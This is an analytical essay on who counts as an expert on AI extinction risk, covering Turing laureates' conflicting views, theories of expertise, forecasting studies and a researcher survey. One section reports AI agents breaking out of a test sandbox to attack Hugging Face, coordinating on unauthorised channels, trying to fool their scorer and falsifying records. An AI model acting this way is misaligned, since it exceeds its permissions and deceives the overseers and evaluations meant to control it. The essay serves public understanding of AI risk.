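# Who Counts as a Technical Expert on AI Risk, and How to Weigh Experts Who Disagree

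## The dispute over who is a technical expert on AI risk

AI researchers disagree about whether AI could one day kill everyone, and about which of them are qualified to answer. This danger is an existential risk, meaning a risk of human extinction or of a permanent and severe loss of human control over the future. In the field, a person's p(doom) is their stated probability that AI will cause such a catastrophe.

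Most readers cannot work through the arguments about AI risk themselves and have to defer, which means moving their own belief towards another person's because that person holds it. Deferring is harder when a field's leading figures disagree, as they do here. Three computer scientists shared the 2018 Turing Award, the highest prize in their discipline, for the work on neural networks that underlies today's AI systems. By 2026, two of them were warning of catastrophe and the third was dismissing the idea.

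### The positions in autumn 2026

The argument reached a wide public in early September 2026, when Jacob Coxon resigned from the AI company Anthropic. Coxon, who is 27, had spent three years at OpenAI and Anthropic on pretraining, the stage in which a model learns from a very large body of text. According to International Business Times' *Five Leading AI Experts Warn Superintelligence Could Kill Humans*, he wrote that those who develop the technology "earnestly believe" it could wipe out humanity before the decade is over. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, replied that Coxon was correct and put his own figure above 10% within the next decade. (Alignment is the work of making an AI system pursue what its developers or users intend.)

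Geoffrey Hinton, a Turing laureate who has since won a Nobel Prize, told the BBC's *Newsnight* on 9 September that a 10% chance of AI killing all humans within a decade did not seem an unreasonable estimate. He added that "nobody knows how to estimate it", a caveat that many retellings omit.

Yann LeCun, who shared the prize with him, takes the opposite view. Forlini (2026) reported in *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction* on 1 October that LeCun was not worried "at all" about AI wiping out humanity. In the interview, the headline's "zero concerns" referred to a run of incidents in which AI agents had got out of control, including the July break-in by OpenAI agents at Hugging Face, an online hub for AI models. LeCun blamed the incidents on poor oversight and design. Park Ji-eun (박지은, 2026) reported in *얀 르쿤 "AI 인류 지배는 공상과학"…개발 속도조절론에 반박* that he gave fuller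 reasons in Seoul on 12 October. He said that outside mathematics and software, current AI mostly reproduces existing human knowledge. He also said that progress comes gradually and in many areas at once, so no superhuman system will suddenly appear and take over. With proper safety standards, he thinks AI development is safer than building a jet.

Andrew Ng, who helped launch the research group Google Brain, sides with LeCun. In mid-September he called the extinction warnings "much more science fiction than science" in a television interview that Asianet Newsable summarised. Ng accepts that AI carries real dangers, including cyberattacks, but he regards them as practical engineering problems to address with better testing and safeguards.

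Yoshua Bengio, the remaining laureate, chairs the International AI Safety Report. In March he told Canada's House of Commons that models able to "evade human control" were "on the horizon". He is worried about future systems. The report's 2026 edition found that current systems are not capable of taking control of humanity, according to International Business Times.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, will not give a percentage. He has no degree but has written about the dangers of advanced AI for more than twenty years. According to Singal's *How To Navigate The Increasingly Unhinged AI-Commentary Cacophony*, he started out as an optimist. He states his conclusion in the title of his 2025 book with Nate Soares, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. "It" is superintelligence, a system that far surpasses people at thinking. A step below that is artificial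 general intelligence, or AGI, which matches or exceeds people at most cognitive work, though definitions vary from survey to survey. The fear of superintelligence rests on two ideas, set out in New Humanist's *He who fights monsters... and AI*: that such a system's goals may differ from ours, and that whatever its goals are, it will seek resources and remove obstacles. Theorists call the second idea instrumental convergence, meaning that agents with very different goals would tend to pursue the same means, such as staying in operation and gaining resources.

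In *AI Experts on Catastrophe Scenarios*, on their book's website, Yudkowsky and Soares complain that people in Silicon Valley trade p(doom) figures "a bit like baseball cards". They argue that even a p(doom) of 5% would be reason enough to shut down the whole field.

Other critics know AI systems well and object on different grounds. Timnit Gebru led Google's AI ethics team until she lost the job over a paper on the biases and costs of language models, according to El País' *Emily Bender y Alex Hanna* (2026). She then founded the research institute DAIR. In Democracy Now!'s *The Real Existential Risk Is AI CEOs Avoiding Oversight* (2026), she called the existential claims overblown and complained that company leaders advertise "faulty, unreliable systems" as superintelligent. Heidy Khlaaf, a safety specialist at the AI Now Institute who used to work at OpenAI, was among the experts the magazine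 WIRED consulted that autumn. According to a summary by the Romanian news agency Mediafax, she warned that putting today's models into nuclear operations could cause catastrophic failures. She also said that people often discuss human extinction without quantifiable evidence, while concrete technical dangers need rigorous evaluation. Sara Hooker, an AI researcher who once worked with Google, also asks for evidence in NDTV's *Extinction Not A Credible Risk*. She recalls that OpenAI's Sam Altman once thought GPT-2, a model that now looks primitive, was too dangerous to release.

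McQue (2026), in *The AI safety debate is confusing*, describes a range of competing voices, which is more accurate than a split between optimists and pessimists. Khlaaf can foresee a nuclear accident and Ng can foresee a wave of cyberattacks, but neither accepts the extinction warnings.

### How credentials entered the argument

People have speculated about machines surpassing their makers for nearly as long as computers have existed, and Burden, Clarke and Whittlestone trace this history back to Alan Turing in *From Turing's Speculations to an Academic Discipline*. The dispute over credentials, which are visible signs of competence such as a degree, a post, a prize, a citation count or a record of built systems, is more recent. When the philosopher Nick Bostrom published *Superintelligence* in 2014, and Stephen Hawking, Elon Musk and Bill Gates voiced similar worries, critics could easily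 point out that none of them did AI research. In early 2015, Popular Science claimed in a headline that AI researchers knew better than to share Gates's fears.

Supporters answered by citing eminent researchers who took the risk seriously. The blogger Scott Alexander compiled such researchers' views in May 2015, and Krakovna (2015) reported Alexander's selection criteria in *What AI Researchers Say About Risks from AI*. Each person had to work in AI or machine learning, be either a full professor at a good university with many highly cited papers or a well-respected scientist at a big company, and have made several strong statements supporting the idea of a near-term leap in machine intelligence or of extreme risk from it. Such a list can refute the claim that no serious researcher worries, but it cannot show how common the worry is, because the last criterion excluded everyone who did not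 share it.

Alexander also noticed that the two sides in 2015 recommended nearly the same things. Both thought that a few bright people should start on the problem and that nobody should panic or ban research, though sceptics stressed the second point and believers the first. This agreement depended on a shared belief that human-level AI was far off, and it ended when capable language models arrived.

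In a spring 2023 *Time* article, Yudkowsky called for a halt to advanced AI development. *Red teaming existential risk from AI*, a critical essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, quotes his phrase "Many researchers steeped in these issues, including myself", an unusual appeal to authority because it rests on time spent with the problem and mentions no post or prize. The essay replies that experts who are all prone to the same biases are a poor substitute for evidence, however many there are. According to City Journal's *Should We Pause AI?*, some of the press corps laughed when a reporter later asked the White House press secretary about Yudkowsky's claim that everyone on earth would die.

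That May, two events made it harder to laugh at the fear that AI could cause human extinction. Hinton left Google so that he could, in his words, "talk about the dangers of AI". Hundreds of scientists and technology leaders, including Bengio, also signed a one-sentence statement that ranked the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war as a global priority. How much their signatures prove is a separate question, but sceptics could no longer dismiss the fear by pointing out that the people who held it worked in other fields, and they adjusted their response. *Existential Risk?* appeared about a week after the statement, as a letter from DeepLearning.AI, the teaching company that Ng founded. It conceded in its first lines that "prominent computer scientists" held the fear, and asked for a conversation about realistic risks.

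By September 2026 the credential being cited had changed again, from eminence to employment at a leading company. Coxon was not as eminent as Hinton, and his post carried weight because of where he had worked. Samuel Marks, a colleague of Hubinger's, added that "the more senior the employee, the more concerned they are". In *We're all going to die, but not from AI*, the science writer Philip Ball attacked the coverage's assumption that the people who make the technology must know best. He quoted the linguist Emily Bender, who had lamented "how expertise is being constructed in this news cycle". The makers do have a case for their own authority, but only on particular claims, and most of the news coverage did not distinguish one claim from another.

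The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus raised a more precise objection, which Talking Points Memo's *More Questions About AI Dangers, With Pointers From Gary Marcus* endorses. He argued that most of the alarmed insiders know very little about the fields from which they imagine extinction would come. The complaint in 2015 was that worried people did not know enough about AI, whereas now it is that they know AI but not enough about anything else. These demands are compatible, though some critics may be moving the goalposts. A forecast that an AI system will design and release a lethal virus involves both neural networks and virology, and a person could know too little about either.

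Public argument about the warnings has meanwhile focused on whether they are sincere and whether the companies gain from the alarm. AI as Normal Technology's *A big-tent or small-tent AI safety movement?* raises a possibility that few people consider, which is that the warnings may be "sincere but simply wrong". That correction seems right to me, but it also applies to LeCun, who is plainly sincere and could also be wrong.

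### What "technical" means

Much of this dispute depends on what "technical" means. People on every side use the word to describe claims, arguments and each other, and they mean three different things by it.

A claim can be technical in the sense that it concerns how AI systems work. For example, commenting on the Hugging Face break-in, LeCun told Forlini that the sandboxes (closed-off computing environments) in which OpenAI had meant to keep its agents were "leaky and horribly designed". An engineer with access to the set-up could confirm or refute that. In *The AI Safety Debate Needs AI Skeptics*, Salvaggio (2025) claims authority on the same basis, presenting himself as someone who looks at what systems can do and how people use them, rather than how people imagine using them someday.

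A claim can be technical in method, meaning that somebody reached it by proof, calculation or experiment. Instrumental convergence, for example, can be argued in words that any attentive reader can follow. If a theorist instead defines an idealised agent, lists the goals it might have, and proves that most of those goals favour staying switched on, the result is technical in method, even though the proof describes no machine that anyone has built.

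A claim can also be technical only in the sense that the person making it has technical training. In the City Journal article, the writer says that "as someone with a technical background" he saw nothing to chuckle at in the White House exchange. His background may have helped him judge, but his view that the warning deserved no laughter is not a claim about how any system works, and no experiment supports it.

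Hubinger's figure of more than 10% shows how easily the different meanings of "technical" can be confused. Hubinger is undoubtedly technical, but the subject is only partly so, because the figure depends both on whether engineers can align a superintelligence and on what governments and rival companies do. The method used to reach the figure is not technical at all. Big Technology's *It's Time to Bring Some Sanity to the AI Risk Conversation* argues that the percentages given by laboratory employees make predictions "seem math-based" when they are guesswork. Hinton likewise said on CNN that anyone who estimates such probabilities is "just making a wild guess".

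Big Technology also calls the risk completely unquantifiable, which overstates the difficulty. People make useful probability estimates about elections and wars without a formula, and others can later score those estimates for calibration, or how closely the stated probabilities match how often the events happen. Researchers used this general kind of scoring to identify superforecasters, people who were highly accurate in past forecasting tournaments. Nobody will ever be able to score a p(doom) this way, because there won't be a series of human extinctions to compare it with. Any trust it deserves has to rest on the argument behind it or the forecaster's record on other questions.

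### Doing the work and talking about it

In 2002, the sociologists Harry Collins and Robert Evans proposed classifying experts by what they can do rather than by their credentials. Contributory expertise is the ability to do a field's work. Interactional expertise is the ability to discuss that work competently without doing it. People acquire it through long immersion in conversation with those who do the work.

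Collins had himself in mind, among others. He had spent years among physicists who study gravitational waves, and in a test that became public in 2006, he and one of those physicists answered the same questions in writing. Nine researchers in the field then tried to pick out the real physicist. Seven could not decide, and two chose Collins. He could not have built a detector, but he could follow an argument between people who build them and notice when one of them dodged a question. A good science journalist or a legislator's aide needs roughly the same ability.

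Contributory expertise also does not require a credential. Collins and Evans give the example of sheep farmers in Cumbria, in north-west England, after fallout from Chernobyl reached their hills in 1986. The farmers knew the land and how their flocks grazed. Government scientists had degrees, but their advice was worse than it could have been because they did not draw on the farmers' knowledge.

Two more labels are useful in the AI dispute. A builder trains or engineers machine-learning systems, and a theorist works on advanced AI mainly through argument or mathematics about systems not yet built. Hinton, Bengio, LeCun and Ng are all builders with contributory expertise in machine learning, so that expertise alone cannot settle which of them is right. Gebru and Khlaaf have contributory expertise in the study of AI's present harms and in safety evaluation.

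Yudkowsky is a theorist, and his lack of a degree is weaker evidence against his expertise than his critics suppose, for the same reason that it was weak evidence against the farmers'. But his case differs from theirs because their knowledge had been tested by whether their lambs lived or died. Whether Yudkowsky has contributory expertise depends on whether people can tell good reasoning about superintelligence from bad. His supporters think that the arguments are open to inspection and that he has spent longer on them than almost anyone. A sceptic can reply that long practice without correction makes someone fluent but does little to improve their judgment.

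Marcus's objection can also be put in these terms. Builders have contributory expertise in one link of a chain, and often lack even interactional expertise in the others. Nuclear war is a good example because people with the relevant knowledge have studied it. The Los Angeles Times' *How AI could put humanity at risk* (2026) reports that researchers at RAND, a policy research organisation, concluded that AI could not "at present" bring about the use of nuclear weapons because of strict safeguards in the command and control systems. They added that this could change if governments built AI into the chain of decision or if a system gained unauthorised access. Judging the current safeguards requires knowledge of launch procedures, which experience with neural networks does not provide. Whether an AI system could break into the network is a question for a security researcher. Juan Andrés Guerrero-Saade,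 a security researcher who sits on OpenAI's Frontier Risk Council, told the newspaper that the extinction arguments "don't really hold water". Given his field, his opinion carries more weight on intrusions than on pathogens.

Some commentators claim a competence from outside these fields. In Breakthrough Journal's *p(Doom) Is Stupid*, the two authors begin by admitting that they have no special knowledge of AI or computer science. They offer instead long practice in separating real environmental dangers from apocalyptic ones. Collins and Evans call this referred expertise, meaning expertise taken from one field and applied in another. It can be useful, because someone who has watched several predicted catastrophes fail to happen knows where such predictions tend to rest on hidden assumptions. But that experience also brings a habit of expecting the next prediction to fail, and the authors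 describe themselves as long-standing proponents of technological progress.

Nobody has contributory expertise on superintelligence itself, because that expertise comes from doing the work and nobody has built or run such a system. "We've never created beings that may soon be smarter than us," Hinton said on *Newsnight*. Builders extrapolate from what they know of present machines, and theorists reason from general principles about agents. Hinton is extrapolating, and so is LeCun when he says that no such system will suddenly appear.

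## Which claims experience of building AI systems bears on

The prediction that advanced AI will kill everyone combines at least five claims:

1. AI systems will surpass people at most cognitive work, and fairly soon.
2. Training will give those systems goals that their developers did not intend.
3. Developers will fail to notice the fault, or to correct it, in time.
4. A system with the wrong goals will be able to do harm that nobody can undo.
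5. Companies and governments will not do enough to stop it.

Anyone who expects extinction by this route has to accept all five claims, so a sceptic needs to reject only one, and sceptics differ over which. LeCun, for instance, doubts that a superhuman system will appear suddenly and thinks that competent engineers can contain a faulty one. The claims also affect each other, since a company racing a competitor has less time to look for faults.

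People who build AI systems learn a lot about how to train them and find their faults. This work also gives them some basis for predicting how fast the field will progress. They learn very little from it about what a pathogen could do or how a government would respond.

### When experience makes a judgment trustworthy

The psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Gary Klein spent their careers on opposite sides of a dispute about expert intuition. Kahneman ran experiments in which professionals' intuitions went wrong. Klein studied fire commanders who made good decisions within moments, usually without comparing any options. When they wrote *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009) together, they expected to disagree but found that they mostly agreed. They concluded that an expert's intuition deserves trust under two conditions. The environment has to offer valid cues, meaning regular connections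 between what a person can observe and what happens next, and the person needs enough practice and feedback to learn those cues.

A fire commander who senses that a building is about to collapse meets both conditions, because buildings usually give early signs and the commander has seen many fires. Nurses in neonatal intensive care also meet them. Some could spot a dangerous infection before the blood test came back positive, although they could not at first explain how. A stock trader has no valid cues to learn, because if public information reliably predicted a share's price, the price would already reflect it. Even a good commander can lose the advantage of experience in an unfamiliar situation, such as a skyscraper fire that has damaged the heat shielding on the building's supports.

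Kahneman and Klein also found that a person's confidence is a poor guide to accuracy, because a lucky guess and a skilled judgment feel the same to the person making them. Expertise tends to be "fractionated", meaning that the same professional is good at some tasks and poor at others. Auditors, for example, may judge accounts receivable well and signs of fraud badly. Similarly, an AI researcher could be excellent at predicting whether a training run will succeed and no better than anyone else at predicting what a superintelligence would do.

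These conditions apply to intuition, where the expert gives no reasons others could check. An explicit argument can be sound even if its author has never had feedback. But much of what the public hears from both sides is closer to intuition, including Hinton's 10% estimate and LeCun's statement that he isn't worried at all.

The philosopher Nathan Ballantyne (2019), in *Epistemic Trespassing*, defines epistemic trespassers as people who are competent in one field and pass judgment in another where they are not. One of his examples is Linus Pauling, who won Nobel Prizes for chemistry and peace, and who later promoted large doses of vitamin C as a treatment for cancer. Medical trials did not support this claim. Ballantyne argues that we should doubt that trespassers are reliable.

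Builders can trespass as well as theorists. A theorist with no degree looks like an obvious trespasser, but so is a builder who predicts how governments will behave. Ballantyne discusses questions that need the evidence and skills of several fields, and on such a question a specialist from any one field is partly an outsider. The risk of extinction from AI is such a question. A charge of trespassing therefore carries some weight against a person's view on one of the five claims, but much less against their overall conclusion, because nobody is an expert in all the fields involved.

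### The builders' case and the reply to it

Rodney Brooks made the builders' case well in a 2017 interview with TechCrunch. He had directed MIT's AI laboratory and co-founded iRobot, which makes robot vacuum cleaners. He said that the famous people who called AI an existential threat did not work in AI, and that people who did work in AI knew how hard it was to get anything working well enough to sell.

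That autumn, in his essay *The Seven Deadly Sins of AI Predictions*, he explained where he thought outsiders went wrong. They see a machine do one thing well and assume it has the wider competence a person would need to do it. They also treat future technology as magic. If a machine is far enough beyond anything we understand, nobody knows its limits, so nobody can disprove a claim about what it could do. And they imagine a superintelligence arriving in a world otherwise like ours, although people would have lived with many less capable machines first and adapted to them.

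Brooks illustrated the first mistake with a program that could label a photograph as people playing Frisbee in a park. A person who could do that could also say what shape a Frisbee is and roughly how far someone can throw one, but the program could not. Today's chatbots answer such questions easily, so the example is dated. His point about adaptation holds up better, and LeCun made a similar one in the Seoul remarks that Park (박) reported.

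The strongest argument for giving weight to builders' experience is that building provides feedback. People who build AI systems have made thousands of small predictions and seen many of them fail, including some that looked certain on paper. Theorists of superintelligence have never had their ideas about it tested in this way.

Michael I. Jordan, a machine-learning pioneer who taught at Berkeley and now works at the French research institute Inria, put the case more harshly in an interview with the newspaper Libération. *Michael I. Jordan on AI* (Cerf, 2026) reports him saying that many of the young people who raise the alarm "aren't really engineers" and have never worked where disciplined teams make products for real people. He made a similar objection to Hinton, who has never created a company that offers such products. Jordan finds none of the steps credible in the argument he attributes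 to Hinton, which is that we have worked out how the brain functions, that we can reproduce it in silicon, and that many copies could then pool what each of them learns until they became superintelligent.

Hinton's research underlies the products that Jordan has in mind, so a test of expertise that Hinton fails is too narrow. The description also doesn't fit Coxon, who worked on pretraining. Jordan is right, though, that serving real users provides hard feedback that research alone may not. That feedback shows whether a product works, but a company can have a great deal of it and still know little about how systems more capable than its own behave.

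Theorists reply that knowing present systems is not the same as knowing future ones. A weak system's safe behaviour is evidence about a strong one only if the two are alike in the ways that matter, and a system that could recognise a test or plan around its overseers would differ in those ways. Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist who puts his p(doom) at 99%, adds that most AI researchers specialise in a single branch, such as computer vision. He argues that this does not make them experts in AI safety, just as a software developer is not necessarily an expert in cybersecurity.

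If this reply is right that present systems are a poor guide to future ones, theorists lose a source of evidence too. They also have to explain why their general principles about agents will hold for future systems when the builders' generalisations will not. Some theorists offer reasons, which have to be judged as arguments.

The online essay *The Epistemic Authority of Deep Learning Pioneers* examines how much the successes of Hinton, Bengio and LeCun should add to the credibility of their predictions about superintelligence. The three backed neural networks through years of slow progress, when most of the field preferred symbolic methods, and so showed better judgment than their peers. But the essay argues that they were right partly for the wrong reason. They liked neural networks because they resembled the brain, whereas the networks probably succeeded because they can represent information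 in a very large number of dimensions. Like nearly everyone, the pioneers also failed to predict how fast AI would advance in recent years. The essay recommends giving their views more weight than most other people's, but less than those of an equally eminent climatologist on global warming. That seems sensible, but it doesn't help when Hinton and LeCun disagree, because they share the same successes.

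Jacob Steinhardt, a machine-learning researcher at Berkeley, described the underlying difference in a 2022 series of essays as one between an "engineering" approach to AI safety and a "philosophy" approach. The engineering approach works from the bottom up, drawing on experience with existing and past systems, and concentrates on problems that are already serious or are small now but likely to grow. The philosophy approach starts from the limiting case of very advanced systems. People who take it are willing to use thought experiments that would be implausible for today's systems, and to reason about abstractions before they know many details.

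Steinhardt thought his fellow engineers undervalued the philosophy approach. Machine-learning systems had repeatedly gained new kinds of behaviour as they grew, so someone who extrapolated only from the current generation would keep being surprised. But the philosophy approach relies on long chains of reasoning, which can go wrong at any step without any experiment to reveal the error. The two approaches also do not divide people neatly into two groups. Hinton spent his career on the engineering side, but he uses what Steinhardt calls the philosophy approach when he warns about beings smarter than ourselves, because he is reasoning about the limit of AI capability.

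### How soon systems will surpass people

Builders have an advantage in predicting AI's progress because they see new results first. They also find out within months whether a new model is better than the last one, so their short-range predictions about familiar tasks come close to meeting Kahneman and Klein's conditions. Predictions that look decades ahead do not meet them, and Kahneman and Klein cite long-term political forecasting as a task at which experience does not help.

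Two studies from 2025 tested the foresight of people who work with software and AI on much easier questions than the arrival of superintelligence. METR, a non-profit that measures what AI systems can do, ran the first. It gave 16 experienced programmers 246 real tasks on open-source projects they already knew well, and decided at random for each task whether they could use AI tools. The programmers predicted beforehand that the tools would reduce their working time by 24%, but they took 19% longer when they could use AI. Even after finishing, they believed the tools had made them about 20% faster.

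METR also asked outside specialists to predict the result. Economists expected AI to reduce the time by 39% and machine-learning experts expected 38%, so knowing how the systems work gave them practically no advantage.

The programmers' mistake after the event is the more revealing one, because they had just done the work. They lacked the relevant feedback, since a programmer who finishes a task with AI never sees how long it would have taken without it. Daily use can therefore make someone more confident without making them more accurate.

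The trial was small and used tools from early 2025 on code that the programmers knew intimately, which left AI little room to help. In February 2026 METR reported on a follow-up with newer tools. The new estimates leaned towards a speed-up, but METR considered them unreliable, partly because many programmers had become unwilling to do certain tasks without AI. The original result therefore doesn't show how useful today's tools are, but it is still good evidence of how badly skilled people can judge the effect of a technology they use every day. These programmers expected too much of AI, whereas the pioneers underestimated its recent progress, so a reader cannot correct builders' forecasts by always adjusting them in the same direction.

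In the second study, *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models*, Wen and colleagues took pairs of competing research ideas from published papers and asked which idea in each pair had performed better on standard tests. On ideas about language processing, 25 human specialists chose correctly 48.9% of the time, about the same as chance. A language model that the team had trained on such comparisons and connected to a tool for finding related papers chose correctly 64.4% of the time.

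The result is surprising because choosing promising ideas is a large part of a researcher's job. Kahneman and Klein's conditions suggest an explanation. The model's success indicates that there were valid cues to learn, but the specialists probably had too little practice at learning them. A researcher sees only a modest number of ideas through to a result, while the team had about 6,000 pairs available for training. The test was also hard because published papers leave out most of the ideas that any specialist would reject at once, and a specialist's skill may lie largely in rejecting those.

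Both studies weaken the claim that builders have special foresight. Neither tested theorists, who may well have done no better.

### What training produces, and whether anyone notices

Builders have their richest experience with how training affects a system's behaviour. They regularly deal with reward hacking, which Forlini (2026) explains in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*. In reinforcement learning, a model learns by trial and error to maximise a reward, and sometimes it gets the reward in a way its trainers never intended. METR (2025) examined such cases in its own tests and concluded from the models' written reasoning that they had cheated despite having information that users would not want this. Theorists had long argued that powerful optimisers would exploit gaps between the reward and what trainers intend. Builders know what these gaps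 look like in practice and which fixes tend to keep working.

The conclusions one draws from the Hugging Face break-in of July 2026 depend heavily on the question one asks about it. OpenAI had been testing its agents' hacking skills on a set of problems, some of which turned out to be impossible. LeCun blamed the sandboxes, and told Forlini that the agents were "doing exactly what they've been asked to do" and that the incident was "totally preventable". Jordan gave Cerf a similar account, blaming bad engineering practices and saying that OpenAI had let the agents do whatever they wanted.

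LeCun makes one claim about the containment and another about the agents. The first is plausible. OpenAI acknowledges in *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) that the models ran under reduced safeguards and exploited weaknesses in shared infrastructure. But independent investigators have not confirmed how poor the sandboxes were. Greenblatt (2026) notes in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that the effectiveness of the safeguards was outside the scope of the investigation he took part in.

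Greenblatt, who works at the safety organisation Redwood Research, and two METR employees spent six days at OpenAI studying the agents. They published the results as METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). They had about 1,300 records of what individual agents did, along with the agents' written reasoning. OpenAI had meant to keep the agents apart, but roughly 1,200 of them communicated through an improvised message board. About 700 joined the attack, even though they acknowledged in their reasoning that it was outside their assigned tasks. The most common reason they gave was to find out how the automatic scorer worked so that they could fool it.

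This is hard to reconcile with LeCun's statement that the agents did exactly what OpenAI had asked. OpenAI describes the agents' actions as misaligned with the goals of their tasks. LeCun could answer that OpenAI had in effect asked for a high score, and that the agents pursued one. Outsiders could not check the wording because, as Forlini pointed out, OpenAI's August report left out the prompt. But if that is his answer, he is describing the problem that worries theorists, a system that pursues the measure its developers set and disregards what they wanted.

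The records do not support the most alarming interpretation either. Greenblatt writes that the agents rarely seemed motivated to deceive humans, since they aimed most of their concealment at the scorer. Some agents joined the attack to get credentials or shared computing resources. The evidence so far fits both instrumental convergence on a small scale, as a theorist might see it, and software searching for points, as a builder might. The evidence is also limited because METR had to leave much of the analysis to AI agents that it describes as often unreliable, and OpenAI chose the period that the investigators examined.

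Better sandboxes would probably have prevented the break-in. They would not have changed the agents' goals, which matter more if future systems become harder to contain. LeCun's expertise is relevant to sandboxes, though a security engineer would be a better source even on those.

The incident also bears on whether developers would notice a fault in time. According to Forlini, OpenAI did not know about the break-in until about a week after it happened, because its monitoring had failed to alert the researchers running the tests. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July. The next day OpenAI asked Hugging Face, as a customer, whether the attack had affected OpenAI's data. An internal alert on 19 July led OpenAI to discover that its own agents were responsible. The company later conceded that some early signals could have prompted a faster response. According to Greenblatt, agents had been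 using unauthorised message boards during training since May.

OpenAI says it has patched the vast majority of the reward hacks it "has observed", which leaves out any it missed. Developers get feedback only on the faults that someone finds, so a team that misses many faults can feel just as competent as a team that misses few.

Kahneman and Klein borrow the term "wicked" for environments in which experience teaches the wrong lesson. Their example is an early twentieth-century doctor who often sensed that a patient on his ward was about to develop typhoid. He examined these patients by touching their tongues, without washing his hands in between. Many of them then fell ill, which confirmed his faith in his intuition. Software testing is usually less misleading. But if a system behaved well only when it was being tested, each successful test would make its developers more confident without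 making them any safer. The agents in the July incident falsified some of their own records, though the falsifications the investigators found were small and easy to notice.

### Irreversible harm and the response to it

Marcus's objection applies most clearly to claims about what a misaligned system could do to the world. Builders can say how well a model designs a protein or finds a weakness in a network, but they often know little about the harm that could follow. Virologists, epidemiologists and security researchers know more because they have had feedback from real outbreaks, accidents and intrusions. But none of them has faced an opponent more capable than the best human experts, so they are in the position of the commander at the skyscraper fire.

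The possibility of irreversible harm also limits the builders' best argument, because people can learn from failures only if they survive them. Jordan told Cerf that chemical engineers would never have allowed explosions just to see how badly things could go wrong. That is true, but chemical engineers learned much of their caution from accidental explosions and leaks. An explosion at Flixborough in England killed 28 people in 1974, and a gas leak at Bhopal in India killed thousands in 1984. Governments tightened safety rules after both.

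If the first serious failures of advanced AI are limited, as these were, then Brooks and LeCun are probably right that engineers will correct the technology as they go. Yudkowsky expects the first failure of a superintelligence to be the last. Much depends on whether dangerous abilities arrive gradually enough to cause smaller accidents first, and whether people act on those accidents. Brooks and LeCun are confident that the abilities will arrive gradually, and their experience gives some support for that, but only from systems less capable than their makers.

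Whether companies and governments would act is a question about institutions. Employees such as Coxon and Hubinger have relevant experience, because they have seen how their own companies behave when a safety concern threatens a launch date. They cannot learn from that alone how a rival company or a foreign government would behave. Regulators, diplomats and historians of arms control are better placed to judge this, but they have not earned much trust in their intuitions either. In a review that Kahneman and Klein cite, court judges and intelligence analysts are among the professionals who perform poorly despite long experience.

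LeCun's comparison with jets assumes proper safety standards, so it depends partly on this political question. As an engineer, he can judge whether such standards would work, but he has no special knowledge of whether anyone will adopt and enforce them. Aircraft are safe partly because regulators can ground them. His remark that the July incident was totally preventable raises the same difficulty, because OpenAI had the means and motive to prevent it and did not.

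### Whether sceptical builders know the arguments

Theorists often suspect that builders dismiss the danger because they have never studied the case for it. In *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, Field (2025) tried to find out whether this is true. He emailed a survey to 1,090 people, most of whom had published at NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, and 111 (about 10%) responded. All the respondents had either studied machine learning at graduate level or worked in the field for at least a year. About two-thirds were academics and 16% worked in industry. Field defined AGI as AI that is better at scientific and technical research than the best human scientists.

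Respondents rated their agreement with nine statements from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). The first column of figures gives the share of all respondents who agreed, and the others give each group's average rating.

| Statement | All who agreed | Safety researchers | Academics | Industry |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AGI is too far away to be worth worrying about | 42% | 1.86 | 3.18 | 2.93 |
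| Some AIs, now or in future, may have welfare that we should care about | 57% | 4.29 | 3.29 | 3.21 |
| Existing machine-learning methods can produce AGI | 27% | 3.57 | 2.40 | 2.29 |
| Future AIs will be tools without goals of their own | 37% | 2.57 | 3.09 | 3.50 |
| Catastrophic risks are generally overstated | 43% | 1.57 | 3.27 | 3.57 |
| We can always turn off AIs that behave badly | 35% | 1.29 | 2.93 | 2.71 |
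| Self-preservation drives will emerge in advanced AIs | 51% | 3.71 | 3.35 | 3.36 |
| Safety work often slows progress and wastes time | 17% | 2.14 | 2.29 | 1.86 |
| Technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks | 77% | 4.71 | 3.95 | 3.71 |

Field sees two worldviews in the answers. Some respondents regard AI as a controllable tool, and others expect it to become an uncontrollable agent. Yet most respondents in every group thought technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, and few dismissed safety work as a waste of time. The groups differed much more on whether people could simply turn off a badly behaved system.

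He also asked how well people knew various terms. 63% had never heard of instrumental convergence or had only heard of it, about 16% knew a little about it, and 21% knew it well or fairly well. The paper's abstract wrongly states that only 21% had heard of the term, so journalists who quote it will understate how familiar AI researchers are with the term.

People who knew the term better were less likely to think that catastrophic risks are overstated. The correlation was -0.23, where 0 means no relationship and -1 a perfect inverse one. Field calls the link between unfamiliarity and lower concern strong, but it accounts for only about 5% of the variation in people's answers. Some other comparisons look more striking. For example, 15% of respondents who knew about scalable oversight (methods for supervising systems more capable than their supervisors) agreed that we can always turn an AI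 off, compared with 41% of the rest.

Field suggests that some scepticism may come from unfamiliarity with the research, but his data fit other explanations equally well. People who are already worried about AI have more reason to read about it, and those who find the early arguments unconvincing tend to stop reading. People who know the vocabulary of astrology are presumably more likely to believe in it, but nobody treats that as evidence for astrology. People can also know an idea without knowing its name. Just over half of the respondents agreed that self-preservation drives would emerge in advanced AI, a central part of instrumental convergence, although most of them barely knew the term.

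The figures for safety researchers need particular caution because the group was about ten people (9.3% of the sample), most of them from the Cambridge fellowship programme in which Field himself did the survey. The averages may rest on only seven people, since each of the nine could come from seven respondents but not from ten. One person changing their mind could then move an average by half a point. These researchers also knew somewhat less about machine learning than the other groups did, especially its harder concepts. Each side therefore knows less about the other's field, and a builder could cite the same survey to argue that the worried group does not understand the systems it worries about.

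A reading experiment in the survey could have given better evidence about cause and effect. Field randomly assigned each respondent one of four short texts. Three were warnings about advanced technology from the AI researcher Stuart Russell, the computer scientist Bill Joy and the former OpenAI employee Leopold Aschenbrenner. The fourth was a WIRED article about AI that did not mention AGI or existential risk. When respondents rated the statements again, their concern had risen slightly, but the differences were not statistically significant. Field takes this to suggest that the two worldviews are robust, but the experiment was too small to establish that. Only 87 people continued past the reading, or about 22 for each text. Reading an extract for a few minutes is also a weak test of how serious study would affect people's views.

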